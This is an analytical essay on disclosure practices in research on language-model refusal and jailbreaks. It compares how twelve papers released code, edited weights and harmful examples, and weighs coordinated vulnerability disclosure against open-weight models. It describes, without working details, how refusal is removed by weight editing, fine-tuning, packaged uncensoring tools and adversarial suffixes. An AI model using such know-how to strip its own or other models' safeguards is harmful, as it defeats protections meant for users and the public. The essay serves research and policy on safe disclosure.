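# Disclosure practices in research on refusal mechanisms and jailbreaks

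## Refusal, jailbreaks and the choices authors make when they publish

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Its initial training, on a very large body of text, teaches it to write but not to refuse requests consistently. It learns to refuse during fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers show it example conversations or mark some of its answers as better than others. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, say fine-tuning aims to make the model both helpful and harmless, so that it does what ordinary users ask but declines dangerous requests.

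Refusal is the trained behaviour of declining a request that the model classes as harmful. It is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, along with everything else the model can do, rather than in a separate list of forbidden topics. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) point out that models also decline when a request lacks a necessary detail or requires something the model can't do, and that they sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake. The debate over disclosure is about the refusal of harmful requests.

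A jailbreak is any technique that makes a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks consist only of wording, which anyone can try. Others alter the model itself, which requires a copy of its weights. Developers have not solved the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite a recent jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when they wrote in August, to help with cyberattacks.

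### Why explaining refusal can disable it

Some researchers study refusal internals, the representations and components inside a model that produce refusal. They might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model refuses, but the pattern could accompany refusal without causing it. To test this, they can interfere with the pattern and watch what the model does. If refusals stop, they have good evidence that the pattern is a cause, but they also have a model that no longer refuses. Because the same experiment supports the explanation and breaks the safeguard, researchers can't separate the two by writing carefully.

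Arditi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 13 open-weight chat models from five model families. In each model they found a refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks, and partly controls, whether it refuses. Joad and colleagues later called that account incomplete because different kinds of refusal have different directions. This correction matters less for disclosure than for the science, since Arditi and colleagues had already presented their result in 2024 as both an explanation and a new jailbreak.

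Arditi and colleagues defend publishing their method for removing refusal from open models. They argue that people could already do this by fine-tuning, so a simpler method only "marginally lowers the bar" and leaves the overall risk of releasing such models about the same. They add that policymakers need a scientific consensus on how fragile current safeguards are.

The first argument is about counterfactual effect, the difference between what attackers could do after a publication and what they could have done without it. It is reasonable, but it depends on how many people were held back by the awkwardness of the older methods, which the paper does not estimate. The second argument is stronger but covers less. A consensus needs a convincing, checkable result, but perhaps not every file produced along the way.

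### Open-weight and hosted models

How much a warning to the developer can achieve depends on whether the model is open-weight or hosted. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls, and outsiders can reach it only through the developer's service, so the developer can change it at any time.

When somebody reports a jailbreak of a hosted model, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the changed version at once. The developer of an open model cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it, released weights "cannot be recalled". The developer can issue an improved version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the update works only if downstream developers choose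 to adopt it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a user who holds the model can also trivially switch off any external safeguard that came with it, such as a filter, and no one can centrally monitor what users do with their copies.

Private warnings achieve least for open-weight models, which is a particular problem for research on refusal internals because much of it is done on those models. Researchers outside the company that built a model generally need its weights to read and alter what happens inside it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with making independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent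 benchmarks.

It is less clear whether a finding on an open model endangers a hosted one. A method that edits weights is useless to an attacker who can't access them. Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not generalise to the leading proprietary models, and they say the evidence is unclear on whether jailbreak prompts built on open models also work on hosted ones. If an author reported such a finding to the developer of a hosted model, the developer might find it interesting but have nothing to fix immediately.

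### The five choices

An author has to decide whether to release the code or modified weights, how much of the prompts and outputs to print, whether to notify developers, and whether to delay publication. Each decision affects readers, rival researchers, developers and attackers differently.

Releasing code helps other researchers most, because they can check that a result is real and build on it without guessing at details. Joad and colleagues, for example, set part of their procedure to match the public implementation of the 2024 work, which makes the disagreement between the two papers much easier to interpret. Developers can also run the code on a model before they release it. An expert attacker could probably rebuild a simple method from the paper's description, so the code would save them only time. Someone with no programming skill may not get the code to run. The release probably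 helps people in between to do harm, since they can follow instructions but wouldn't have written the program themselves. The size of that group depends on the method, and so does the value of withholding the code, which protects rather little if the text alone is enough to rebuild the technique.

Modified weights are the edited model itself, ready to run. Releasing them lets other groups examine the exact model that the authors measured. But anyone with the original model and the code can usually produce a near-identical copy, so the extra scientific benefit over releasing code looks small. The extra help to a misuser is larger, because downloading a finished model takes hardly any skill, and the upload is as permanent as any other release of weights. The counterfactual objection applies here too, since similar models are already available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model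 Risk Management* counts thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and model-sharing sites also carry "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models edited so that they rarely refuse.

Readers need examples of the prompts researchers gave and the outputs that came back. A common way to measure refusal is to count stock phrases of apology, and Arditi and colleagues concede that this does not show whether the answer that replaces the apology is coherent or harmful. A few printed outputs let readers judge whether the model gave dangerous help or confident nonsense. The risk of printing examples depends on the kind of jailbreak. If the wording of the prompt is the attack, printing it in full gives anyone a working tool, at least until the developer reacts. If the researchers edited the model, the prompts are just harmful questions, often from published test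 sets, and the sensitive part is the answer, because correct instructions for a weapon are dangerous whichever model wrote them. The usual compromise is redaction, which means removing or obscuring parts of prompts or outputs before publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work at a high level once a fix is in place or a set period has passed.

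Giving notice means telling the affected developer about a finding before publishing it. This gives the developer time to respond, which also benefits users of a hosted model, and it doesn't help attackers unless the report leaks. The developer is the party best placed to abuse a private report, by playing it down or keeping it quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to do this, because admitting to a universal jailbreak, one that works consistently across many kinds of harmful request, damages their reputation. (Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for these companies, so he has both direct experience of the process and a stake in it.) Giving notice also exposes researchers to legal risk, because probing a hosted model for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, and legal protection for good-faith security work may not cover it.

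Notifying a developer privately is valuable because publication is delayed. During this embargo, attackers who haven't found the flaw themselves don't learn of it, but neither do other researchers, other companies with the same weakness, or the public. An author who waits for a fix may also end up publishing a claim that nobody outside the company can check. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observe that users of a hosted model can't easily see which version they are using and that the problem can't be reproduced after a fix. With an open model, a delay might help the developer with the next release, but it doesn't protect copies people have already downloaded.

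### How disclosure works in ordinary software

The software security community settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure as its answer to the questions of notice and delay. The finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time. Cattell and colleagues trace the cybersecurity community's disclosure practices back about 30 years. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the bodies that shaped the process, has taken reports since 1988 and passed them between finders and vendors.

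Coordinated disclosure starts when a researcher finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. The vendor then acknowledges the report. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and partner bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, suggests allowing two to three business days for this. Next, the vendor checks that the flaw is real, ranks it against other work, and prepares a fix, which it should ideally show to the researcher before release. An advisory describing the flaw and the remedy is then published, and customers install the update.

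The fix comes before publication for a reason given in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, which warns that telling the public about a problem they can't yet fix can give an adversary the advantage until they can. Publication is still necessary because it tells customers that they have something to install, and the 2026 guidance discourages silent fixes because fewer people deploy them.

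The vendor also can't delay disclosure indefinitely. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact a vendor that doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, even if no patch exists. The 2026 guidance tells vendors to avoid blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements, which forbid researchers to reveal findings without consent. It also warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may find the same flaw independently and each extra participant makes a leak more likely.

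### Where the software analogy fails

All of this works best when one vendor owns the product, the flaw is a definite mistake, and a patch removes it, but refusal does not fit any of these conditions well.

The 2024 refusal-direction result held across five model families from several companies, so there was no single vendor to notify. Jailbreaks of hosted models can also work across several companies' systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, describes "universal flaws" that affect many AI systems at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead use "universal" for jailbreaks that work across many requests, and a jailbreak can be universal in either sense or both. Companies that receive reports don't pass them on by default, so the finder has to contact each company separately, on a different form each time. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure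 Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

Software has this problem too, because many products share components. The CERT/CC guide has advice for cases with many vendors, and such cases are a large part of why coordinators exist. So the single-vendor difficulty seems to come from the lack of an institution, which people could build. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute seem to see it as an open question. In a joint post, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they ask whether collaboration could help with attacks that transfer across models.

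Identifying a discrete bug is harder. In ordinary software, an attacker either gets past the password check or doesn't, and an engineer can often point to the faulty line. Cattell and colleagues argue that machine-learning models lack such distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so one bad answer may not indicate a flaw. They compare this to a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly worthless but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. On that view, a reliable jailbreak deserves a report and a single harmful output often doesn't, but where to draw the line depends on how often the failure occurs and on judgement. Severity is no easier to assess, and the two British agencies ask how anyone should grade a weakness without knowing where the model is in use.

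Cattell and colleagues note that fixing a flaw in a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, which is unlike correcting a line of code. Practitioners disagree about how serious a problem this is for hosted models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak. Google, which excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, has said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject this, arguing that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

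Both sides could be right, since blocking a reported technique may be quick while making a model that resists the next one may be very slow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own evidence suggests this. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Blocking one of those jailbreaks is useful, but it leaves the developer with a great many more to block.

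For open-weight models, the patch fails for a more basic reason. The person misusing the model would have to install the repair, and prefers the model without it. In ordinary software, by contrast, customers who read the advisory want the update because the flaw puts them at risk.

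## What papers on refusal internals released, 2023 to 2026

Researchers' disclosure choices are visible in their papers' links to code, appendices of examples, and statements on ethics or release. The twelve papers compared here, one from June 2024 and eleven from 2026, differ in how they handle similar material. They are too few, and too unevenly spread over time, to show what the field usually does.

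### Coding rules

The table includes papers whose main claim is about how refusal works inside a model. Code counts as released if the authors link to it or announce its release, and as promised if they say it will follow. The column on vectors and edited weights covers files that could make a model refuse less, along with any edited models. A vector is the list of numbers that specifies a direction inside a model. Harmful examples include both requests and answers. Notice counts only if it came before publication, and a delay counts only if the authors held the work back for safety reasons.

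"Not reported" means that the main text and closing statements don't mention the matter. A researcher may still have written to Meta or Google, for example, and left that out of the paper. Four of the papers support this kind of entry. For the other eight, the table relies on their introductions or their statements about ethics, limitations or release, and it has "not coded" where these don't settle the question. This leaves more gaps in the table, but treating an omission from a short ethics statement as an omission from the whole paper would inflate the tallies.

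### The 2024 refusal-direction paper as a worked example

Arditi and colleagues released their work in stages. Two of them posted initial experiments on a Llama 2 model to a research forum in 2023. By late April 2024 the group had posted a preview of the full result there, with the method, sample outputs and a notebook for running a demonstration. The paper followed well over a month later, in June, with a link to the code on its first page. This staging doesn't resemble an embargo, because each release made more of the method public.

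The group's case for publishing changed between the preview and the paper. In the preview they argued that disclosure introduced no new risk, citing fine-tuning and the fact that developers had also published the base version of each model, from before any safety training. In the paper they concede that the method lowers the bar "marginally", and they no longer mention base models in the ethics paragraph. That omission was probably wise. They explain in an appendix that base models don't follow instructions by default, which makes them a poor substitute for a chat model that has stopped refusing.

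The ethics paragraph puts the computing cost of jailbreaking a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning a chat model of that size cost under $200 and cut its refusals to about one percent. Saving about $195 would matter little to anyone who already had the skill, but the saving in effort may matter more. When Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model for comparison, the training took about ten minutes, but they first had to assemble a set of harmful answers, which they say takes "non-trivial effort". Their own method needs no such answers. The word "marginally" therefore seems fair for the money saved but perhaps understates the labour saved.

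The paper also prints harmful outputs. The main text includes the start of an invented news story that defames a US president. An appendix adds a blog post making light of stalking, a blackmail message, and a message pressing a secretary for intimate images. A person could write any of these without a model. The preview came closer to technical help because it printed the openings of a bomb tutorial and a phishing email. The paper does include a bomb request in another appendix, where the group use it to test whether the edited model can still repeat a refusal sentence when told to.

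The paper includes the full text of one ready-to-use attack, an adversarial suffix, which is a string of apparently meaningless text that jailbreaks a model when a user adds it to a request. The researchers studied it on the smallest of their 13 models, which has 1.8 billion parameters, and they report difficulty finding strings that work across prompts and on other models. Publishing the suffix therefore gives misusers a tool against one very small model that anyone can already download and alter, while letting other researchers check an analysis that rests entirely on that string.

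The main text doesn't mention edited weights, notice to developers or a delay. The acknowledgements thank people who commented on drafts but don't mention a report to any of the companies whose models the group altered. All three entries are therefore "not reported".

### The other eleven papers

Several later papers tested or extended the 2024 result. Joad and colleagues examined kinds of refusal that it had left out. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases of open models and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove. Shi and colleagues showed that the attack still works on a model with 320 billion parameters. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) looked for refusal in models with less common architectures, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examined why pushing a model's internal activity along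 a refusal direction changes its behaviour. *SafeEvo* (2026) studied the mechanisms that safety training produces.

Other authors ask why refusal works unevenly. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, explain why models answer hazardous multiple-choice questions that they would refuse in open form. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, trace failures of refusal across 18 languages. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) covers refusal of cybersecurity requests.

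*C-ΔΘ* (2026) presents a way to strengthen refusal for chosen categories of request by editing a small part of the weights. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) is a borderline case for the sample because it mainly covers an attack through the vectors that hobbyists share to adjust a model's behaviour, but its proposed defence depends on the refusal direction.

| Paper | Date | Models studied | Code | Vectors or edited weights | Harmful examples printed | Notice reported | Delay reported | Reason given |
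|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | June 2024 | 13 open | Released | Not reported | Requests, answers, one adversarial suffix | Not reported | Not reported | Fine-tuning already works; policy needs evidence |
| *C-ΔΘ* | Feb 2026 | Not coded | Promised | Strengthened models promised; files that could suppress refusal only after vetting | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Auditors can check the edit |
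| Joad and colleagues | Feb 2026 | 3 open | Released | Not reported | Not coded | Not reported | Not reported | Motivates more robust alignment |
| *What Drives Representation Steering?* | Apr 2026 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Prompt jailbreaks already exist; helps defence |
| *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* | June 2026 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Authors argue for publishing early | Maintainers can act before sharing grows |
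| Ifebi and colleagues | July 2026 | 3 open | Released, with benchmark | Not reported | Requests, under a content warning | Not reported | Not reported | English-only tests hide risks |
| *Not All Refusals Are Equal* | July 2026 | Not coded | Promised on publication | Weights withheld | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Uncensored models already available |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Sept 2026 | Open models | Not coded | No jailbreak artefacts | Answers only as aggregate rates | Authors say they follow disclosure norms | Not coded | Defence requires explaining the mechanism |
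| Shi and colleagues | Sept 2026 | 1 open (320B) | Withheld | Edited weights already public; fitted direction withheld | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Attack already public; helps defenders more |
| *SafeEvo* | Oct 2026 | Public models | Released, anonymised | No attack artefacts | No harmful answers released | Not coded | Not coded | Better alignment methods |
| Young | Nov 2026 | 10 open | Released | Most edited models released | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | Auditors need to compare releases |
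| Epifantsev and colleagues | Nov 2026 | 2 open | Released | Not reported | Hazardous content left out | Not reported | Not reported | More valid safety tests |

### Code and edited weights

Six of the twelve papers come with code and two more promise it. Shi and colleagues withhold theirs, and the other three entries are not coded. Authors seem to treat code as a normal part of a paper even when they are careful about everything else. *SafeEvo*, for example, acknowledges that its experiments are "in principle an uncensoring recipe" and promises to release no attack artefacts. It also comes with anonymised code, and its appendices give the exact values and protocol for the interventions that suppress refusal. This is consistent only if research code doesn't count as an attack artefact, which is a defensible view because nobody could reproduce the result without those details. Still, someone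 who read only the ethics statement would underestimate how much is public.

Edited models that refuse less are public in two cases. Young releases most of the models from the study, some behind a gate that approves requests automatically. This gate might record who asked, but it doesn't keep anyone out. Young withholds five edited versions of Gemma 2, a Google model, because of licence terms. The decision doesn't seem to have been based on danger, because the public models include edited versions of the newer and larger Gemma 4.

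In the other case, Shi and colleagues studied a model whose edited weights were already public, but they withheld their implementation, the fitted direction and their prompt sets. This material would mostly help someone who wanted to uncensor another large model of similar design, since anyone who wants an uncensored copy of this one needs only the public weights. If that was the concern, withholding the material makes sense, although the paper describes the method and an expert might be able to rebuild it.

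Four papers set explicit limits on what the authors will share, and *C-ΔΘ* has the most detailed plan. Its authors promise to publish their code, along with models that refuse more, but they withhold the intermediate files that an attacker could most easily use to make models refuse less. Researchers can request those files and go through vetting. No other arrangement in the table makes access depend on who is asking. The authors don't claim that this makes misuse impossible, only that they have left out what would speed up an attack most. The protection therefore depends on how much work it would take to recreate the missing files from the public ones.

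*Not All Refusals Are Equal* publishes its method but not its weights, a policy it calls "transparency without enablement". It also notes that uncensored versions of leading models are readily available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If so, releasing one more edited model would have added little danger. Withholding the weights may still be a sensible precaution, because most readers of the paper can do without them. The other two papers with explicit limits, *SafeEvo* and *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, rule out releasing attack or jailbreak artefacts in general terms.

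### Printed examples

Two papers in the table print harmful examples, and three others include a statement that they leave such material out. The remaining seven are not coded, so the column doesn't show which practice is more common.

Two of the papers print examples. Arditi and colleagues show what an edited model wrote, which is of little use to anyone. Ifebi and colleagues print the jailbreaks themselves, which are harmful requests translated or otherwise altered to test whether the model still recognises them. The handful in the appendix matters less than the benchmark on GitHub, which has 55,440 prompts, half of them harmful, all derived from 385 requests in an older public test set. The paper also charts how often each kind of alteration worked in each language.

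Ifebi and colleagues concede that this makes "vulnerable language–attack combinations accessible". They say they reduce the risk by emphasising why refusal fails instead of supplying optimised attacks or harmful answers. Withholding the attacks and answers does limit the risk, since readers don't get the dangerous content directly. Emphasising the explanation is a weaker safeguard, because a list of which alterations succeed is useful to an attacker with or without an explanation. The argument for disclosure is that speakers of less widely used languages have weaker protection now, and a developer can't measure the gap without prompts in those languages.

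Epifantsev and colleagues use placeholders in their illustrations to replace the substance of questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards. They print the full wording of the exam-style instructions that suppress refusal. This seems harmless, because the wording is routine for a multiple-choice test and the model replies with a single letter. They also had good reason to print it, since other researchers would need the wording to check their finding that the instruction to answer with a letter causes the effect.

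### Notice and delay

None of the four papers with main-text coding reports notice to a developer or a delay for safety. This count covers only those four papers, not all twelve. In three of them, researchers removed or measured refusal in open models, so there may have been little to report. In the fourth, the multilingual study, Ifebi and colleagues also tested only open models, but anyone can type a translated request into a hosted one. The study doesn't show whether the same prompts work there. Privately messaging a few companies would have taken little effort, and the team may have done so.

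Two further papers use the language of disclosure without describing a private report. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* says it follows "responsible-disclosure norms" for the open-weight models it studies. It is hard to know what this involves, since the usual software practice of reporting a flaw privately and delaying publication achieves so little for such models. The table records the statement but doesn't count it as notice.

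*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* has a section headed "Ethics and Responsible Disclosure" that treats publication itself as the warning. The authors hope it will prompt action from the maintainers of the software projects llama.cpp and repeng, and of collections of steering vectors on Hugging Face. They argue that the practice of sharing such vectors is still small, so publishing now gives maintainers time to add checks before it grows. They also publish a defence that, together with a screening test, stopped the attack in every combination they tried.

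That is a reasonable argument against waiting for years, but a weaker one against writing to the maintainers a month beforehand. Of the papers in the table, this one describes the situation most like an ordinary software flaw, because identifiable people maintain the shared tools and could install a fix. A short private notice would have given them the same defence before attackers read about the weakness. There is no mention in the section of whether the authors sent one.

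### The reasons authors give

All twelve papers contain some reason for doing or publishing the work, but the sample favours papers with an explicit statement on ethics or release. The content of the reasons is therefore more informative than how many papers include one.

Four papers rely at least partly on the argument that attackers already have what they need. Arditi and colleagues point to fine-tuning, and Shi and colleagues say the attack they study is already public. *What Drives Representation Steering?* points to prompts that jailbreak models without access to the weights, and *Not All Refusals Are Equal* cites the availability of uncensored models.

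Each of these claims may have been correct when it was made, but the baseline changes. Joad and colleagues credit the 2024 result with leading to abliteration attacks, and Young dates easy editing of refusal to the same year. By 2026, researchers could cite those attacks as the reason another paper would make little difference. Small changes from individual papers can therefore add up to a large one, which an ethics statement about a single paper will not show.

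The argument that an attack was already public can also understate what is new. Shi and colleagues found that the usual public recipe removed less than a tenth as much refusal from their model as the version they developed. It failed without an error message, so a user might have thought it had worked. The attack was public, as they say, but it barely worked on this model until somebody diagnosed the problem, and their paper contains the diagnosis. A better defence of the paper is their argument that documenting where safety training holds up helps defenders more than attackers. That could well be true, since a developer who tested a large model with the older recipe would have had false confidence in its safety.

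Authors disagree about how much the need for access to the weights limits the risk. *SafeEvo* offers it as a reason to think the risk is limited, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* contrasts it with prompt-based jailbreaks, which need no such access. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* rejects this reassurance in its own case, stating that the barrier does nothing against someone who already has an open model and wants to distribute an uncensored version, and that people are actively doing this. This argument is stronger, because anyone can download the weights of an open model.

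The same ethics statement says the paper exposes no undisclosed vulnerability because every model studied is already public. This doesn't follow, since a public model can have a weakness that nobody has noticed, and the paper describes its method as a new technique. The main justification is stronger. The paper aims to build a defence for architectures that earlier work had neglected, and explaining that defence required revealing where in the model refusal had been found.

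### Differences by year, author and type of model

Researchers working on closely related questions did not follow a single rule about releasing artefacts. In 2026 alone, *C-ΔΘ* made access to certain intermediate files subject to vetting, while Young released whole models with weakened refusal. These examples are enough to show that practices vary, but the sample of twelve papers is small and was chosen for convenience, so it can't show how many researchers follow each practice.

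The table also can't establish whether authors have become more careful over time. The more elaborate release plans all date from 2026, but the only earlier paper in the table is by Arditi and colleagues, from 2024, and Ifebi and colleagues were about as open in 2026. The table has no entries from 2023 or 2025, though important work appeared in both years, and the disclosure choices in that work could easily change the pattern. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, a general approach to finding and controlling concepts inside a model. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues argued that refusal depends on several directions, and Zhao and colleagues separated a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse.

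The comparison by type of author fails for a similar reason. Of the six papers with coded affiliations, three come entirely from universities or research institutes, two have a mix of independent and institutional authors, and one comes from a company, Continuum AI. The company's researchers are the only ones in the table who withhold their code outright, while the other five groups all release theirs. This is consistent with companies being more guarded, but one company is too few to show it, and Continuum AI may have had commercial reasons as well as safety ones. Shi and colleagues mention wanting to build security tools on open models.

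The table includes no papers on closed models, so readers can't use it to check whether authors treat such models differently. If a laboratory published a study of refusal inside its own hosted model, the notice and delay columns would mean something different, because the authors would already work for the developer that an outsider would have to warn. Their colleagues could also change the model before the paper appeared. Readers could infer almost nothing from an entry of "not reported" about whether the developer knew about the findings.

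## Code and modified model weights

Authors in the sample released code much more readily than edited models, and it is sensible to be more cautious with the models. Any release reduces the work a reader must do to go from reading about a weakness to having a model that no longer refuses.

### From a description to a finished model

| Form of release | Work it saves | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
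| Description in prose | Finding the idea | Expertise to work out the details, and time for failed attempts |
| Equations and settings | Working out the details | Programming skill and knowledge of model internals |
| Research code | Writing the program | Enough skill to run unfamiliar software and adapt it to another model |
| Packaged tool | Adapting and repairing the program | A model to edit and a computer that can hold it |
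| Edited model | The edit itself | A computer that can run the model |

Packaged tools probably do the most to reduce the skill needed to remove a model's safeguards. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, Noam Schwartz recalls that this used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. He thinks anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Schwartz runs Alice, a company that does safety testing for model developers, so he has some interest in the problem sounding urgent, and a laptop at that price could handle only fairly small models. But the report describes a tool that automates the whole edit and can finish in minutes, which supports his main point that the work no longer takes an expert.

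*Badllama 3* (2024) puts the computing time needed to remove safety training at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and attributes the fall to better algorithms. These figures exclude the time people spend collecting data and fixing errors, which code and packaged tools reduce.

Someone who downloads an edited model avoids the computing needed to edit it but still needs the hardware to run it. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters takes up at least 35 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor, even when heavily compressed. Few ordinary laptops have that much. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), accepts that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is out of reach for someone working at home. He calls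 this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", since anyone with enough hardware could run an edited copy and sell access to customers, who would need only an account.

A ready-made model may also be worse than the original. Hadley's organisation tested two edited models from public repositories, which complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests, but he notes that removing refusal can damage a model's performance in other ways. Someone who made the edit can test for this damage, but someone who only downloads the model may not know that its answers have become less reliable.

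### The arguments over releasing code

The scientific case for releasing code is strongest when a result depends on details that the paper leaves out. A reader who rebuilds a method from the text and runs into a silent failure like the one Shi and colleagues described might not know whether the original claim is wrong or the new program has a mistake, but could find out with the original code.

Defenders also need to remove refusal to measure the capabilities it blocks. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, compares a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. On Llama 3 models, this gap grew with model size. The comparison requires a version of the model that no longer refuses, so a useful defensive tool has to include a way to produce one. Hadley wants every developer of a frontier open-weight model to attempt this before release and publish the results.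 A large laboratory could write its own software, so public code would mostly help smaller developers and university groups.

Authors lose control of their code once they publish it. Research code is often awkward to use, but other people can tidy it up, extend it to new models and give it a simple interface. An author who judges the risk by how hard the original repository is to use may underestimate that risk. The scientific benefit doesn't require everyone to have access, because a few competent groups can check a result. Choosing those groups is difficult. If authors share only with people they already know, they will tend to leave out students and researchers at less famous institutions, who might be just as likely to find a mistake.

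Authors can sometimes publish the code that measures refusal and withhold the code that removes it. The measuring code lets other researchers run the same test on their own models and gives little help to someone who wants to disable a safeguard. But it doesn't let researchers check the main claim of a paper about removal, that a particular intervention had a particular effect.

### How much withholding code protects

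Withholding code gives little protection when a competent programmer can rebuild the method from a few equations. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs, have made rebuilding even easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) used such agents to turn published jailbreak papers into working programs. Across 30 attacks, the average success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the rate the papers reported.

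That average makes rebuilding from text look easier than it was, because the agents could consult the original authors' code for 22 of the attacks. Going by the published results, the eight attacks they rebuilt from text alone scored on average between four and five points below the original papers. In a separate comparison of five attacks, the mean success rate was 66.5% without the authors' code and 86.3% with it, and the code helped least with the simplest attacks. Fang and colleagues picked some of the five because the rebuilt versions had improved most on the original results, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much code usually helps.

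All 30 attacks work through prompts, and the team leave attacks that need access to a model's internals for future work. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence about editing weights. Agents that can rebuild a complicated prompt attack can probably also program a few equations, but the program can run without errors and the edit can still fail, as the silent failure reported by Shi and colleagues shows.

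For a simple method, an author who prints a full description but withholds the code mainly delays people who can't program and don't use a coding agent. That may still be worth doing, since it has little downside and there are many such people. But an author who believes the method is dangerous would also have to leave details out of the paper, which would make it harder to check. Two papers from 2023 omit details despite this drawback.

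### The 2023 fine-tuning papers

In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They withheld the modified weights, the training data and the training methodology because they were concerned that others could misuse the work. They published the cost and the model's scores on tests of refusal and general ability.

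Lermen and colleagues extended the result to the 70-billion-parameter version and gave a fuller account of their decision. They separated the risk that someone would misuse their model from the risk that someone would copy their work and misuse the copy. They withheld the weights and took security precautions against theft to limit direct misuse. They also withheld the dataset and their exact methods to make copying harder. The paper still names the general technique, and the team offered their set of test requests to anyone who asked.

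In a forum version of their paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish add that nobody outside their research group received the weights, even privately. They believed the concept, cost and results were enough to make their point convincingly, and acknowledged that the paper might inspire others to try the same thing.

This was a reasonable judgement given their message, which was that developers should consider fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights. A developer could test that with its own staff. They could also cite two other groups who had reported similar findings the same year, so readers had to take much less on trust than if theirs had been the only such result.

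Withholding the models seems to have denied attackers a real but modest improvement over what was already public. Gade and colleagues compared their model with the highest-ranked "uncensored" model of the same family on a public leaderboard. The public model followed between 60% and 80% of harmful requests, depending on the category, while the withheld one followed 99.5% in most categories. Human graders also found the withheld model's answers more helpful. In the forum version, Lermen and colleagues describe a smaller difference, with the public models they tried refusing only slightly more often than their own.

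The advantage of withholding the fine-tuning method didn't last long. In 2024, Volkov submitted *Badllama 3* as a four-week project on an AI alignment course. It updated the result to Llama 3, a newer model, and cut the computing time from tens of hours to half an hour and the cost from $200 to nothing. It also released reproducible evaluations. The project description doesn't mention whether Volkov had access to the withheld method, so this isn't a clean test of whether someone could rebuild it from the papers. But *Badllama 3* describes several existing fine-tuning methods that worked, some of them already standard in the industry. This suggests that lacking the withheld method was never the main obstacle, and that ordinary progress in fine-tuning would have surpassed it anyway.

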